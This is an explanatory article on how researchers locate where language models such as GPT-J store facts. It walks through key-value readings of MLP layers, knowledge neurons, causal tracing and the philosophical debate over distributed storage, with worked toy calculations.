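# What it means for a language model to store a fact at a location

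## How a language model completes a factual sentence

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. After training on large amounts of text, it completes many factual sentences correctly, although nobody entered the facts and the network contains no list of them. Since about 2020, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations a trained network carries out, have looked for the parts of the network responsible for particular facts. Some have concluded that a fact is stored in a handful of neurons or a few layers, and others dispute this. An engineer who knew where a wrong or outdated fact was stored might correct it by changing a few numbers instead of retraining the model.

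Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT continues with "Seattle". This standard example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which represents a fact as a triple (s, r, o), with a subject s (Space Needle), a relation r (is in the city of) and an object o (Seattle). The prompt supplies s and r, and the model gives the fact if it continues with o.

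### From prompt to prediction

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) ran a slightly shorter prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", through GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The software first splits the text into tokens, the units the model works with. This prompt has nine: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "the", "city", "of". The fragment "le" will be important because it is the last token of the subject.

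GPT-J is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the nine vectors through its layers. No layer replaces a vector outright. Each one computes two further vectors and adds them to what is already there, so that at any one token position

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the contribution of that layer's attention and m(ℓ) the contribution of its MLP layer (also known as the feed-forward layer). Researchers call the running total h the residual stream.

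Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given position, a head computes how much to draw from that position and from each earlier one, then adds a transformed mixture of their vectors. GPT-type models never draw on later positions, so what GPT-J computes at "le" cannot depend on the words "is in the city of", which come afterwards.

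The MLP layer, by contrast, processes each position separately. It applies the same calculation to the vector at "le" as to the vector at "of".

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, "of", into one score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to one. In this run, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit for "Seattle" is also a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLP layers, apart from a rescaling step. Much of the work on factual recall consists of finding which contributions are large.

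### Weights and activations

This calculation involves two kinds of numbers. Weights are the numbers in the matrices inside each attention head and each MLP layer. Training fixes them, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers that the model computes for each input, such as the residual stream at "le" after layer 15, and they last only until the run ends.

A "location" in the network can be a set of weights or an activation, and the difference matters for storage. Suppose someone types an invented fact into the prompt, "The Blue Tower is in Oslo", and then asks which city the Blue Tower is in. Some activation in that run will carry Oslo, even though no weight needs to have held the fact beforehand. The Space Needle prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the information has to come from the weights. An activation at "le" may still carry it, and an experimenter who finds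 it there has found where the information passes during the run, but not which weights put it there.

Locations also vary in size. A researcher may point to a whole layer, a weight matrix, an attention head, a single neuron, or a direction in activation space, which is a particular combination of many activations. Researchers use directions because models represent far more features than they have neurons, as *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) notes, and so spread each feature over many neurons. Where this happens, which is called superposition, a single neuron may be the wrong unit to look for.

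### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that MLP layers hold facts grew out of a way of reading their formula. An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the layer neuron by neuron. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input vector x is

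MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

with one term for each neuron i. The vector kᵢ, the neuron's "key", comes from the first matrix. Its dot product with x is large when x resembles the pattern that kᵢ picks out. The function f, in the simplest case, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and it sets how much of the neuron's "value" vᵢ, taken from the second matrix, the layer adds to the residual stream. (The keys and values have nothing to do with the quantities of the same names inside attention.)

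A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the residual stream have four numbers, of which the first two describe the landmark in the text, the third favours "Seattle" and the fourth favours "Rome". At the last token of the subject x is (2, 1, 0, 0), and the layer has three neurons:

| Neuron | Key k | k · x | Activation f(k · x) | Value v | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 6, 0) |
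| 2 | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0, 1, 4) | (0, 0, 0.5, 2) |

The layer adds (0, 0, 6.5, 2) to the stream, which now favours Seattle. The keys and values are weights, while 3, 0 and 0.5 are activations. Neuron 1 looks like the place where this network stores the Space Needle's city, though neuron 3 also contributes to Seattle, but less than it does to Rome.

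Real layers have far more neurons. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer. They sampled 160 neurons, collected the 25 text fragments from the training data that most activated each one, and asked graduate students to find what the fragments had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as fragments ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, they were more related to topic, such as television shows.

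The values gave weaker results. The researchers converted each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and compared its top token with the word that actually followed the neuron's most activating fragment. The two almost never matched in the lower layers. In the upper layers they matched 3.5 per cent of the time, which is small but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. Each layer's output also combined the values of many neurons. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. The experiment supports describing an MLP layer as a store of patterns with associated outputs, but it did not show that any neuron held a fact like the location of the Space Needle. The patterns that the students wrote down were mostly much less specific than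 that.

Meng and colleagues kept the idea of keys and values, but they treated all the neuron activations at the subject's last token as a single key, which the second matrix maps to a value. On this reading, a fact would be stored in the matrix as a whole, not necessarily in any particular neuron.

### The three-stage account of recall

Whatever the MLP layers add at "le" still has to reach "of", where the model makes its prediction. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposed an account of the whole route, based on GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J. This account has become the usual starting point, and it has three stages.

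In the early layers, the model adds a lot of information related to the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. To measure this, the researchers converted that vector into a ranking of the vocabulary at each layer, took the top 50 tokens, and counted how many also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". When they zeroed the contributions of the early MLP layers at that position, ten layers at a time, the share in GPT-2 fell by about 88 per cent. Zeroing attention instead reduced it by less than 30 per cent. If the relation comes later in the sentence, it has not yet affected this vector, so at "le", the last token of "Space Needle", the model would be gathering information about the Space Needle in general, including its city.

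Next, information about the relation moves to the final position, where attention then extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector. Experiments that blocked attention support this order. Blocking the final position's attention to the non-subject tokens lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent at the layers where the effect was largest. Blocking its attention to the subject tokens lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent, and the critical layers were later in the network.

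In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 queries, at least one layer's attention contribution to the final position had the model's answer as its top token, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP contributions. Attention extracted the answer selectively rather than copying the most prominent item in the subject's vector, where the answer ranked about thousandth on average just before extraction. When Geva and colleagues examined the attention heads, they found one whose weights alone linked the subject to the answer in 30.2 per cent of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J. This is evidence against the view that only the MLP layers store facts.

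The method's inventors acknowledge its limits. Reading a vector as a ranking of words is only approximate, and works poorly in early layers. Blocking attention at some layers also doesn't rule out that the information had already moved between positions in earlier layers.

The account dates from 2023, and later work has complicated it. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), which mainly studies the model Pythia-2.8b, reports several mechanisms whose contributions add up. Some attention heads extract attributes of the subject regardless of the question. For example, one promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. Others promote many possible answers to the relation, such as a range of countries, almost regardless of the subject. Still others do both, and MLP layers also promote answers of the right type. Most of these mechanisms could not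 produce the correct answer alone, but the model chooses it because their contributions overlap on that answer. If this is right, a model asked for the Space Needle's city would answer "Seattle" partly because some components promote cities in general.

The role of early MLP layers may also depend on the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed this role in GPT and LLaMA models but found that early attention contributed more in Qwen models. The Qwen result is somewhat uncertain because they used 100 sentences per model, and two of their tests disagreed about it before a third favoured attention. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied the enrichment stage more closely in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They agree that it usually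 finishes early, on average by about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. But a typical fact needed several layers, sometimes with gaps between them, and for about four in five facts, a different set of layers could also be enough.

### The knowledge neuron thesis

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues extended the study of neurons from patterns to facts. They used a gradient-based score to find the neurons that contributed most to a correct answer in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in a sentence. Their method selected about four "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of the 36,864 neurons in BERT's MLP layers.

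Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) named the general claim the "knowledge neuron thesis" in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, where they dispute it. The thesis is that a language model recalls facts from its training text through its MLP weights, which work like a key-value memory and so in effect store the facts. On this view, modifying the MLP layers can control which facts the model gives.

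Supporters of the thesis disagree about where facts are stored. Dai and colleagues found most of the neurons they linked to facts in the topmost layers of BERT. Meng and colleagues ran GPT with a corrupted subject and restored individual activations to see which ones brought the answer back. Their results pointed to the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. The two teams studied different kinds of model with different methods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

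### The CounterFact dataset

Much of the evidence for and against the thesis comes from CounterFact, a collection of test sentences that Meng and colleagues built to tell a real change in a stored fact from a model that merely repeats a new word. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), CounterFact draws on ParaRel, an earlier set of paraphrased factual prompts, and the public database Wikidata. Each of its 21,919 records contains a prompt for a fact (s, r, o) and a false object to replace o, such as Paris as the location of the Space Needle. Each also has two paraphrases of the prompt, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the true object, and three openings for longer passages. If the fact is that Paris is in France, Marseille is a neighbouring subject, so an edit that changes the country given for Paris should not change the one given for Marseille.

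A given model may not reproduce every fact in the records. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22.2 per cent of the cases that Meng and colleagues tested. Researchers who want to locate a fact therefore usually keep only the prompts that their model completes correctly. Hase and colleagues kept 652 facts for GPT-J from a tenth of the dataset, and Geva and colleagues kept 1,209 queries for GPT-2. This filter is sensible because researchers cannot trace a fact that the model never gives. It also means the published results describe facts that a model already gives in one particular wording.

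## What a claim that a fact is stored somewhere asserts

A claim about storage has the form "fact F is stored at location L in model M". This does not specify which prompts count as requests for F, what kind of unit L consists of, how large L is, which other places the researcher compared it with, or whether L holds only F. Two people can therefore accept the same experiment and still disagree about the claim because they interpret it differently. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traces the knowledge neuron thesis to the assumption that a few "knowledge storage units" account for each fact, and suggests that this assumption may be too rigid.

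### The parts of the claim

A language model takes text as input, so a researcher studying the triple (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle) has to choose prompts that stand for it, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "To visit the Space Needle, book a flight to". If the neurons found with the first prompt don't affect the model's answer to the second, the finding is more about that sentence than about the fact. The researcher also needs prompts with other answers, because a model that named Seattle for every landmark would still complete the Space Needle prompt correctly. Tracing that answer would locate only the source of the model's general tendency to answer Seattle.

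A claim that a fact is stored somewhere also depends on the unit used to describe the location, such as a layer, a neuron or a direction. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, calls these units mediators, meaning the intermediate things through which a cause has its effect. Going from a layer to one of its neurons makes the location smaller, but going from neurons to directions describes the same activations in different coordinates. A fact that looks scattered in one set of coordinates may look compact in the other.

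The claim is trivial unless the location is much smaller than the model, because any fact that a model gives without help from the prompt is stored in the model as a whole. Dai and colleagues' claim about BERT is strong because they selected only about four neurons per fact, or about one in 9,000 of its MLP neurons. Naming one layer is less precise than naming forty neurons scattered over ten layers, because an MLP layer with 4,096 neurons is about a hundred times as large as that set.

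A claim that a fact is stored at one location also requires a comparison with other locations of the same size, tested in the same way. What an early layer adds to the residual stream often remains there for the rest of the run, so finding Seattle at layer 20 is weak evidence that the fact is stored there if layers 10 to 27 would have given the same result.

"L holds F alone" can mean that L is the only place that holds F, or that F is the only fact L holds. Hochman and colleagues found that a different set of layers was often sufficient for the same fact, which counts against the first meaning. The second is not true of the third neuron in the toy MLP layer above, which contributed to both Seattle and Rome. Someone who wants to erase F completely without changing neighbouring facts has to check for other copies of F and for other facts in L.

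Here is an invented example of a claim with the gaps filled: "For this prompt and twenty rewordings of it, zeroing these four MLP neurons in GPT-J lowers the probability of 'Seattle' more than zeroing any other four, and does not affect the model's predictions of other landmarks' cities." An experiment could refute this claim. It no longer includes the word "stored", and whether that word applies to the neurons depends on what else they could be doing.

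### Storing, carrying, routing and giving access

A claim about storage is a claim about weights, because an activation, such as the vector at "le", may only carry the fact during a run. Attention routes the fact, which means moving it between positions. Suppose a head copies whatever city it finds at the subject's last token to the end of the sentence. It would move Seattle for the Space Needle and Rome for the Colosseum. Without it, the model would lose both answers, although the head's weights contain neither city. But Geva, Bastings and colleagues found heads whose weights alone linked a subject to its answer. Those heads would both route the fact and store at least part of it.

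A part of the model can also give access to a fact without storing it. The model has to combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into a representation of the tower in Seattle rather than a sewing needle. If an early layer does only this, then without it the later layers cannot retrieve the tower's city, architect or height. Asking only about the city therefore doesn't show whether the model has lost the fact or lost access to it. If the model also fails every other question about the Space Needle, lost access is a likely explanation, though removing a part that stores everything about the Space Needle together would produce the same pattern.

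### Why readability does not show use

Many claims about location start from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For the Space Needle, the probe would take the vector at "le" and predict the city. Researchers should test the probe on landmarks outside its training set. Otherwise it may learn each landmark's city from the training labels and use the activations only to identify the landmark.

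If the probe passes, the activations contain information about the city in a form that the probe can read, but the model might not use it. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, (a, b), and is (1, 1) for every landmark in Seattle and (−1, −1) for every landmark in Rome. The next layer ignores b, computes 3a, and answers "Seattle" if the result is positive and "Rome" if it is negative. A probe that uses only b will still be right every time.

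If we set b to −1 while the model processes the Space Needle prompt, the activation becomes (1, −1) and the probe's output changes to Rome, but the model still computes 3 and outputs "Seattle". The city was perfectly readable from b, yet b had no influence on the model's output. In a trained network, b might be a by-product of another calculation, or the model might use it only for questions about the local language.

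A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form too complicated for that probe to detect. Only an intervention, such as changing b, can show whether the model uses the information.

### Three notions of localization

According to a survey of research on knowledge localization, posted as a preprint on August 24, 2026, researchers disagree about where facts are stored partly because they lack definitions. The survey distinguishes three kinds of localization. Localization is representational if a given readout, such as a probe, can reliably recover the fact from a small set of units. It is causal if intervening on a small set of units changes, in specified ways, how the model expresses the fact. It is editable if updating only a small region of the weights can change the fact.

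In the toy case just described, b passes the representational test but fails the causal one. It is harder to say how often the three notions identify different locations in real models. Of the 96 papers in the survey, 24 bear on two of the notions and none on all three. Sixteen of those 24 bear on the representational and causal notions, but a paper may report both kinds of result without comparing the locations. Direct comparisons are mainly between causal and editable localization, and the survey's overview cites only three papers that make them. In one, Hase and colleagues found that a layer's causal score was a poor guide to where an edit would work best. The survey's main direct comparison of representational and causal localization concerns demographic information rather than facts about the world. The models encoded this information strongly in early layers, but most of its measurable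 influence on their behaviour came in later ones. There is least evidence on how representational and editable localization compare.

The survey was a preprint, so it may not have passed peer review. Other readers might sort some of the papers differently, but the distinction doesn't depend on how the papers are sorted.

A location can satisfy any one of the three notions without storing the fact. The vector at "le" could satisfy the first two while only carrying the city. The editable notion concerns weights, but an update might change the model's answer by changing how the model accesses the fact. If all three pointed to the same small region, the case for storage there would be much stronger than with any one alone. According to the survey, nobody has yet rigorously measured all three together.

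### Two facts in one matrix

Even if we know all of a model's weights, there may be more than one answer to where it stores a fact. For example, a matrix can store two facts, that the Space Needle is in Seattle and that the Colosseum is in Rome. The Space Needle has the key k₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and the Colosseum has the key k₂ = (0.8, −0.6). Each key has length one, and the two are at right angles because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The matrix should return the value v₁ = (1, 1) for the Space Needle and v₂ = (1, −1) for the Colosseum. The first number in a value favours city names in general. The second favours Seattle when it is positive and Rome when it is negative.

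To store both facts, multiply each value by its key and add the results:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| v₁k₁ᵀ (Space Needle) | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| v₂k₂ᵀ (Colosseum) | 0.8, −0.6 | −0.8, 0.6 |
| W (their sum) | 1.4, 0.2 | −0.2, 1.4 |

Recall is exact. For the Space Needle, the first output is 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 and the second is −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1, which gives v₁. The same calculation with k₂ gives (1, −1).

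Yet every entry of W is the sum of one number from each fact. The 1.4 in the top left corner is 0.6 from the Space Needle plus 0.8 from the Colosseum. Setting it to zero damages both facts, so the Space Needle now yields (0.16, 1) and the Colosseum yields (−0.12, −1). The neurons don't separate the facts either. If the two numbers in a key are the activations of two neurons, the columns of W are those neurons' values, and both neurons are active for both landmarks. Anyone who looks for the Space Needle fact among the entries or the neurons will conclude that it has no location of its own.

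In terms of directions, the fact does have a location. Subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ from W changes all four entries and removes everything the matrix does along the direction k₁. The Space Needle then yields (0, 0), so its fact is gone, while the Colosseum still yields exactly (1, −1).

However, nothing in W marks out k₁ and k₂. This matrix rotates every vector by the same angle and stretches it by the same factor, so any two directions at right angles could serve equally well as keys. Someone who saw only W could say that it stores (1.4, −0.2) under the key (1, 0) and (0.2, 1.4) under the key (0, 1). k₁ and k₂ are special because the rest of the network sends them to W when the text mentions the two landmarks. The location of a fact in W therefore depends partly on layers outside W.

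The clean separation also depends on the keys being at right angles. If the Colosseum's key were (1, 0), it would overlap with k₁ by 0.6, and a matrix built by the same recipe would return v₁ + 0.6v₂ = (1.6, 0.4) for the Space Needle. The output would still match Seattle best, but with some of Rome mixed in. If a matrix takes n input numbers, at most n keys can be at right angles to one another. If a real matrix holds more facts than that, some keys must overlap, and removing one fact's direction will disturb other facts.

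### The networks of Ramsey, Stich and Garon

Philosophers argued about this long before anyone edited a language model. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich's review of Andy Clark's 1994 book, notes that Clark counted "superpositional storage", in which the same weights hold many items, among the chief attractions of neural networks. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) had earlier drawn a radical conclusion from such storage in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, where they trained two networks small enough to draw on a page and argued that the networks contained no separate part for any of the things they had learned.

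Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Its task was to classify ten sentences as true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six as false, such as "Fish have legs". Each input was a string of 16 binary digits, with the first eight encoding the animal and the last eight encoding what it has. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

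The codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each switch on eight input units, six of which are the same. Both signals then pass through the same four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues contrasted this with a semantic network, an older kind of memory model in which each proposition has its own node with labelled links to other nodes. A researcher can delete one proposition from a semantic network without changing the rest, or ask whether a particular search activated it. In Network A, they argued, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition played a causal role in an answer, because every answer draws on many weights and each weight helps to encode many propositions.

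They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and the philosophers could not match any part of B to the extra sentence. This comparison is weaker than the first argument because networks trained separately may differ widely even when they learn the same list. The differences between A and B therefore don't show how small a change could have added the sentence to A.

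Ramsey and colleagues' larger target was the everyday notion of belief. People explain one another's actions by beliefs that they can gain or lose one at a time, and that may cause one action while playing no part in another. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory worked like Network A, nothing in it would fit that description and beliefs would not exist. They did not claim that human memory does work that way. For the storage of facts, the important step in their argument is the inference from shared weights to the absence of a separate part for each fact.

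### Replies to the argument

Some critics doubted that such networks could ever handle more than a few propositions. Language models have largely answered that doubt, as GPT-2 XL's results on CounterFact show. Ramsey and colleagues had already noted that Network A accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither sentence was in its training set. This generalization makes it harder to say where a fact is stored, because the network must have produced its answer to "Cats have legs" from weights it had adjusted for other sentences.

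Another objection was that a separate code for each proposition might exist but be hard to see. A computer may scatter a text over many memory addresses, yet someone who knows the system can still erase one sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one. The matrix W has such a code, which is visible in its directions but not in its entries. Researchers who look for meaningful directions in language models are, in effect, trying to find such a code in a trained network.

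A more specific proposal was that the code is in the hidden units. When Network A processed "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. That pattern might count as the network's representation of the sentence. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas a memory lasts. In the terms used above, the pattern carries the information but doesn't store it. Their critics then suggested that the memory was the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that a disposition lasts, but denied that one such disposition could be active while another was not, since the same weights underlie both.

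Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepted that many networks have no separate part for each proposition, but denied that this rules out a causal role for the representation of a single proposition. She argued that geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as a distinct cause of the disease, although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Something can be a single item at one level of description and have no clear boundary at the level below. On this view, a fact could be a single item in an account of what a model answers and still be spread over thousands of weights.

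Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, offered a concrete network as a counterexample. They took the argument to rest on the idea that if the connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation in the same connections must be active too. W shows with simple arithmetic how this idea can fail. When the Space Needle's key arrives, the output is

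Wk₁ = v₁(k₁ · k₁) + v₂(k₂ · k₁) = v₁ × 1 + v₂ × 0

This calculation uses all four entries of W, but the Colosseum contributes nothing. If the keys overlapped by 0.6, it would contribute 0.6 times its value. So the question that Ramsey and colleagues called senseless has a numerical answer here.

Opponents of Forster and Saidel replied that the features that act separately in their model are not truly distributed. For W, that dispute depends on the choice of units, because the facts are distributed over the matrix's entries but separate in its directions. But W is a linear matrix with known keys. Network A has nonlinear hidden units, so its output does not split into one term per sentence, and nobody chose its keys in advance.

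Van Gelder (1993), in *Not The Mind's New Science?*, accepted that networks of this kind contain no separate inner states that correspond to beliefs, but he took this as evidence that beliefs were never inner states. They might instead be patterns in what a person does. The same could be said of facts in a language model. GPT-J could give the Space Needle's city over a wide range of prompts without any part smaller than the whole network storing it. Failing to find a location would then be no reason to deny that the model has the fact.

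## Causal involvement: which parts affect the answer

A part of a network is causally involved in a fact if changing the part changes the probability of the correct answer. Let P(o | x) be the probability that the model gives the object o on the prompt x. Let P(o | x, L ← v) be the same probability after an experimenter has set the activation at location L to the value v and let the rest of the network run as usual. Then L is causally involved if

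P(o | x, L ← v) ≠ P(o | x)

This is the weakest of the criteria in use. The change can be tiny and in either direction, and the experimenter can choose any v. Most parts of a network would meet it, so researchers report the size of the change and compare it across locations.

The toy MLP layer with three neurons shows how much depends on v. Their activations were 3, 0 and 0.5, and the layer added 6.5 to "Seattle" and 2 to "Rome". Suppose that these are the final logits and that the model has no other words to choose from:

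| Change | Seattle logit | Rome logit | Probability of Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 2 | 0.989 |
| Neuron 1 set to 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.182 |
| Neuron 3 set to 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.998 |
| Neuron 2 set to 0, its actual value | 6.5 | 2 | 0.989 |
| Neuron 2 set to 1 | 6.5 | 7 | 0.378 |

Neuron 1 behaves as expected of a neuron that holds the fact. Neuron 3 is also involved, but zeroing it makes the correct answer more likely, because it adds more to Rome than to Seattle. Neuron 2 is inactive on this prompt, so it contributes nothing to the answer, but switching it on would have a large effect.

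Most claims about where models store facts go back to two methods from 2021 and 2022, one that scores single neurons and one that restores activations after damage to the input.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

The gradient-based score that Dai and colleagues used on BERT comes from integrated gradients, a general technique for dividing up responsibility for a network's output. They applied it to the MLP neurons at the position of the blank, in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is". If a neuron has the activation w̄ on a given prompt, its score is

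Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that neuron's activation, and P′ is its slope. In practice, this means starting the neuron at zero, raising it to its actual value in 20 steps, and adding up the slopes on the way.

The slope at the neuron's actual value would be misleading on its own. In the toy layer, Seattle is already almost certain when neuron 1 is at 3, so the slope there is only 0.022, and multiplying it by the activation gives 0.065. The integral gives 0.807, which is the total rise in Seattle's probability, from 0.182 with neuron 1 at 0 to 0.989 with it at 3. By this formula, a neuron's score is how much the answer's probability would fall if someone zeroed that neuron and changed nothing else. A high score therefore already implies causal involvement, so it is unsurprising if zeroing high-scoring neurons lowers the answer's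 probability.

To select knowledge neurons from the scores, Dai and colleagues used ParaRel, which gave them 27,738 facts and an average of nearly nine differently worded prompts for each relation. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the maximum. They then kept only those that passed this threshold on a large enough share of the prompts for the same fact, expecting this to remove neurons that responded to grammar or to a particular word. They started the required share at 70 per cent and changed it in steps of five points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average, 4.13, is therefore mostly a result of this setting and is weak evidence about how compactly BERT stores a fact.

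Zeroing the selected neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 per cent. The researchers also ran the same selection using each neuron's raw activation as its score. Zeroing those neurons lowered the probability by 1.47 per cent, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27 per cent. All these changes are relative, so a fall of 29 per cent takes an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.64, which would leave it as the model's first choice.

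Two other results are better evidence that the neurons are related to particular facts. Pairs of facts with different relations shared an average of 0.09 neurons, compared with 1.92 when neurons were selected by raw activation. The neurons' average activation was also higher in web passages that mentioned both the subject and the object, with the object masked, than in passages that mentioned only the subject (0.485 versus 0.019). The two neurons for Dublin as the capital of Ireland were most active on a sentence that called Dublin the country's capital and largest city, and least active on one about visiting "Ireland's famed city". But pairs of facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, nearly a third of the average set. Those shared neurons presumably have more to do with the relation, such as being a capital, than with a particular fact about Dublin.

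### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used to corrupt the subject and restore activations, requires three runs of the model on one prompt.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors, so the model can no longer tell what the subject is and will probably get the answer wrong. The third run starts with the same noise, but at one token position and layer the experimenter overwrites the activation with the saved clean one and lets the later layers compute from there. In the notation of Hase and colleagues, the effect of restoring the activation v is

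p(o | noised s, r, restored v) − p(o | noised s, r)

In GPT-J's run on the Space Needle prompt, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring an activation raised it to, say, 0.401, the tracing effect would be 0.400, or 43 per cent of the drop.

Most facts don't give such a clear result. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15 of 48, the peak for that position. The recovery there peaked at 6.6 points when they restored only MLP outputs and 1.6 when they restored only attention outputs. The researchers also found large effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as they had expected, because the model computes its answer from the residual stream there.

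The peak at the subject's last token was the new finding, and it has more than one possible explanation. Restoring "le" before the first layer repairs only part of the name, because "Space" and "Need" are still noise. By the middle layers, attention has already added information from those two tokens to the clean vector at "le", so restoring that vector supplies the whole name. Some peak in the middle layers would therefore appear even if the network retrieved the city later.

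Meng and colleagues also restored the vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring it at the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not produce this pattern. So a clean vector in the early layers leads to the right answer only if the MLP layers above it can process it. Those layers might be storing the city or only giving access to it, and we can't tell which from a trace that uses only the city prompt.

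The traces concern activations, not weights, so Meng and colleagues tested their storage claim separately with ROME, which edits one MLP weight matrix.

### Traces in newer models and for single facts

The average pattern has held up fairly well outside the GPT family. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports traces for four models, including LLaDA and Dream, which learn to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. All four had the early peak at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLP layers, and two other methods gave consistent results. In Qwen and in Dream, which started from Qwen's weights, early attention also contributed, but less. This partly supports Choe and colleagues' Qwen result, which had been uncertain because restoring attention outputs had a large effect but severing the same layers had hardly any.

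*Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients, and found early and late sites in every language model it tested. The early site included attention and spanned all the subject's tokens. The study also tested LLaVA models, which connect a language model to an image encoder so they can take pictures as input. In these models, only the late site was active. The language models they are built on do use the early layers, so the parts causally involved in a fact seem to depend on whether the subject is given as a name or a picture.

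Traces of individual facts often differ from the average. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, many peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3, others in layers 16 to 20. Niu and colleagues report that many factual traces don't separate into an early MLP site and a late attention site. Some traces may also reflect something other than recall. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) notes that Meng and colleagues relied on CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. A model can complete a prompt correctly without recalling the fact. For example, it might guess from an Italian-sounding name that someone was born in Italy, and tracing that answer would show which parts of the model produced the guess.

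### How the method affects the result

Anyone who runs a trace has to decide how to corrupt the subject, how to measure the answer, and how many layers to restore together. Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied all three in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

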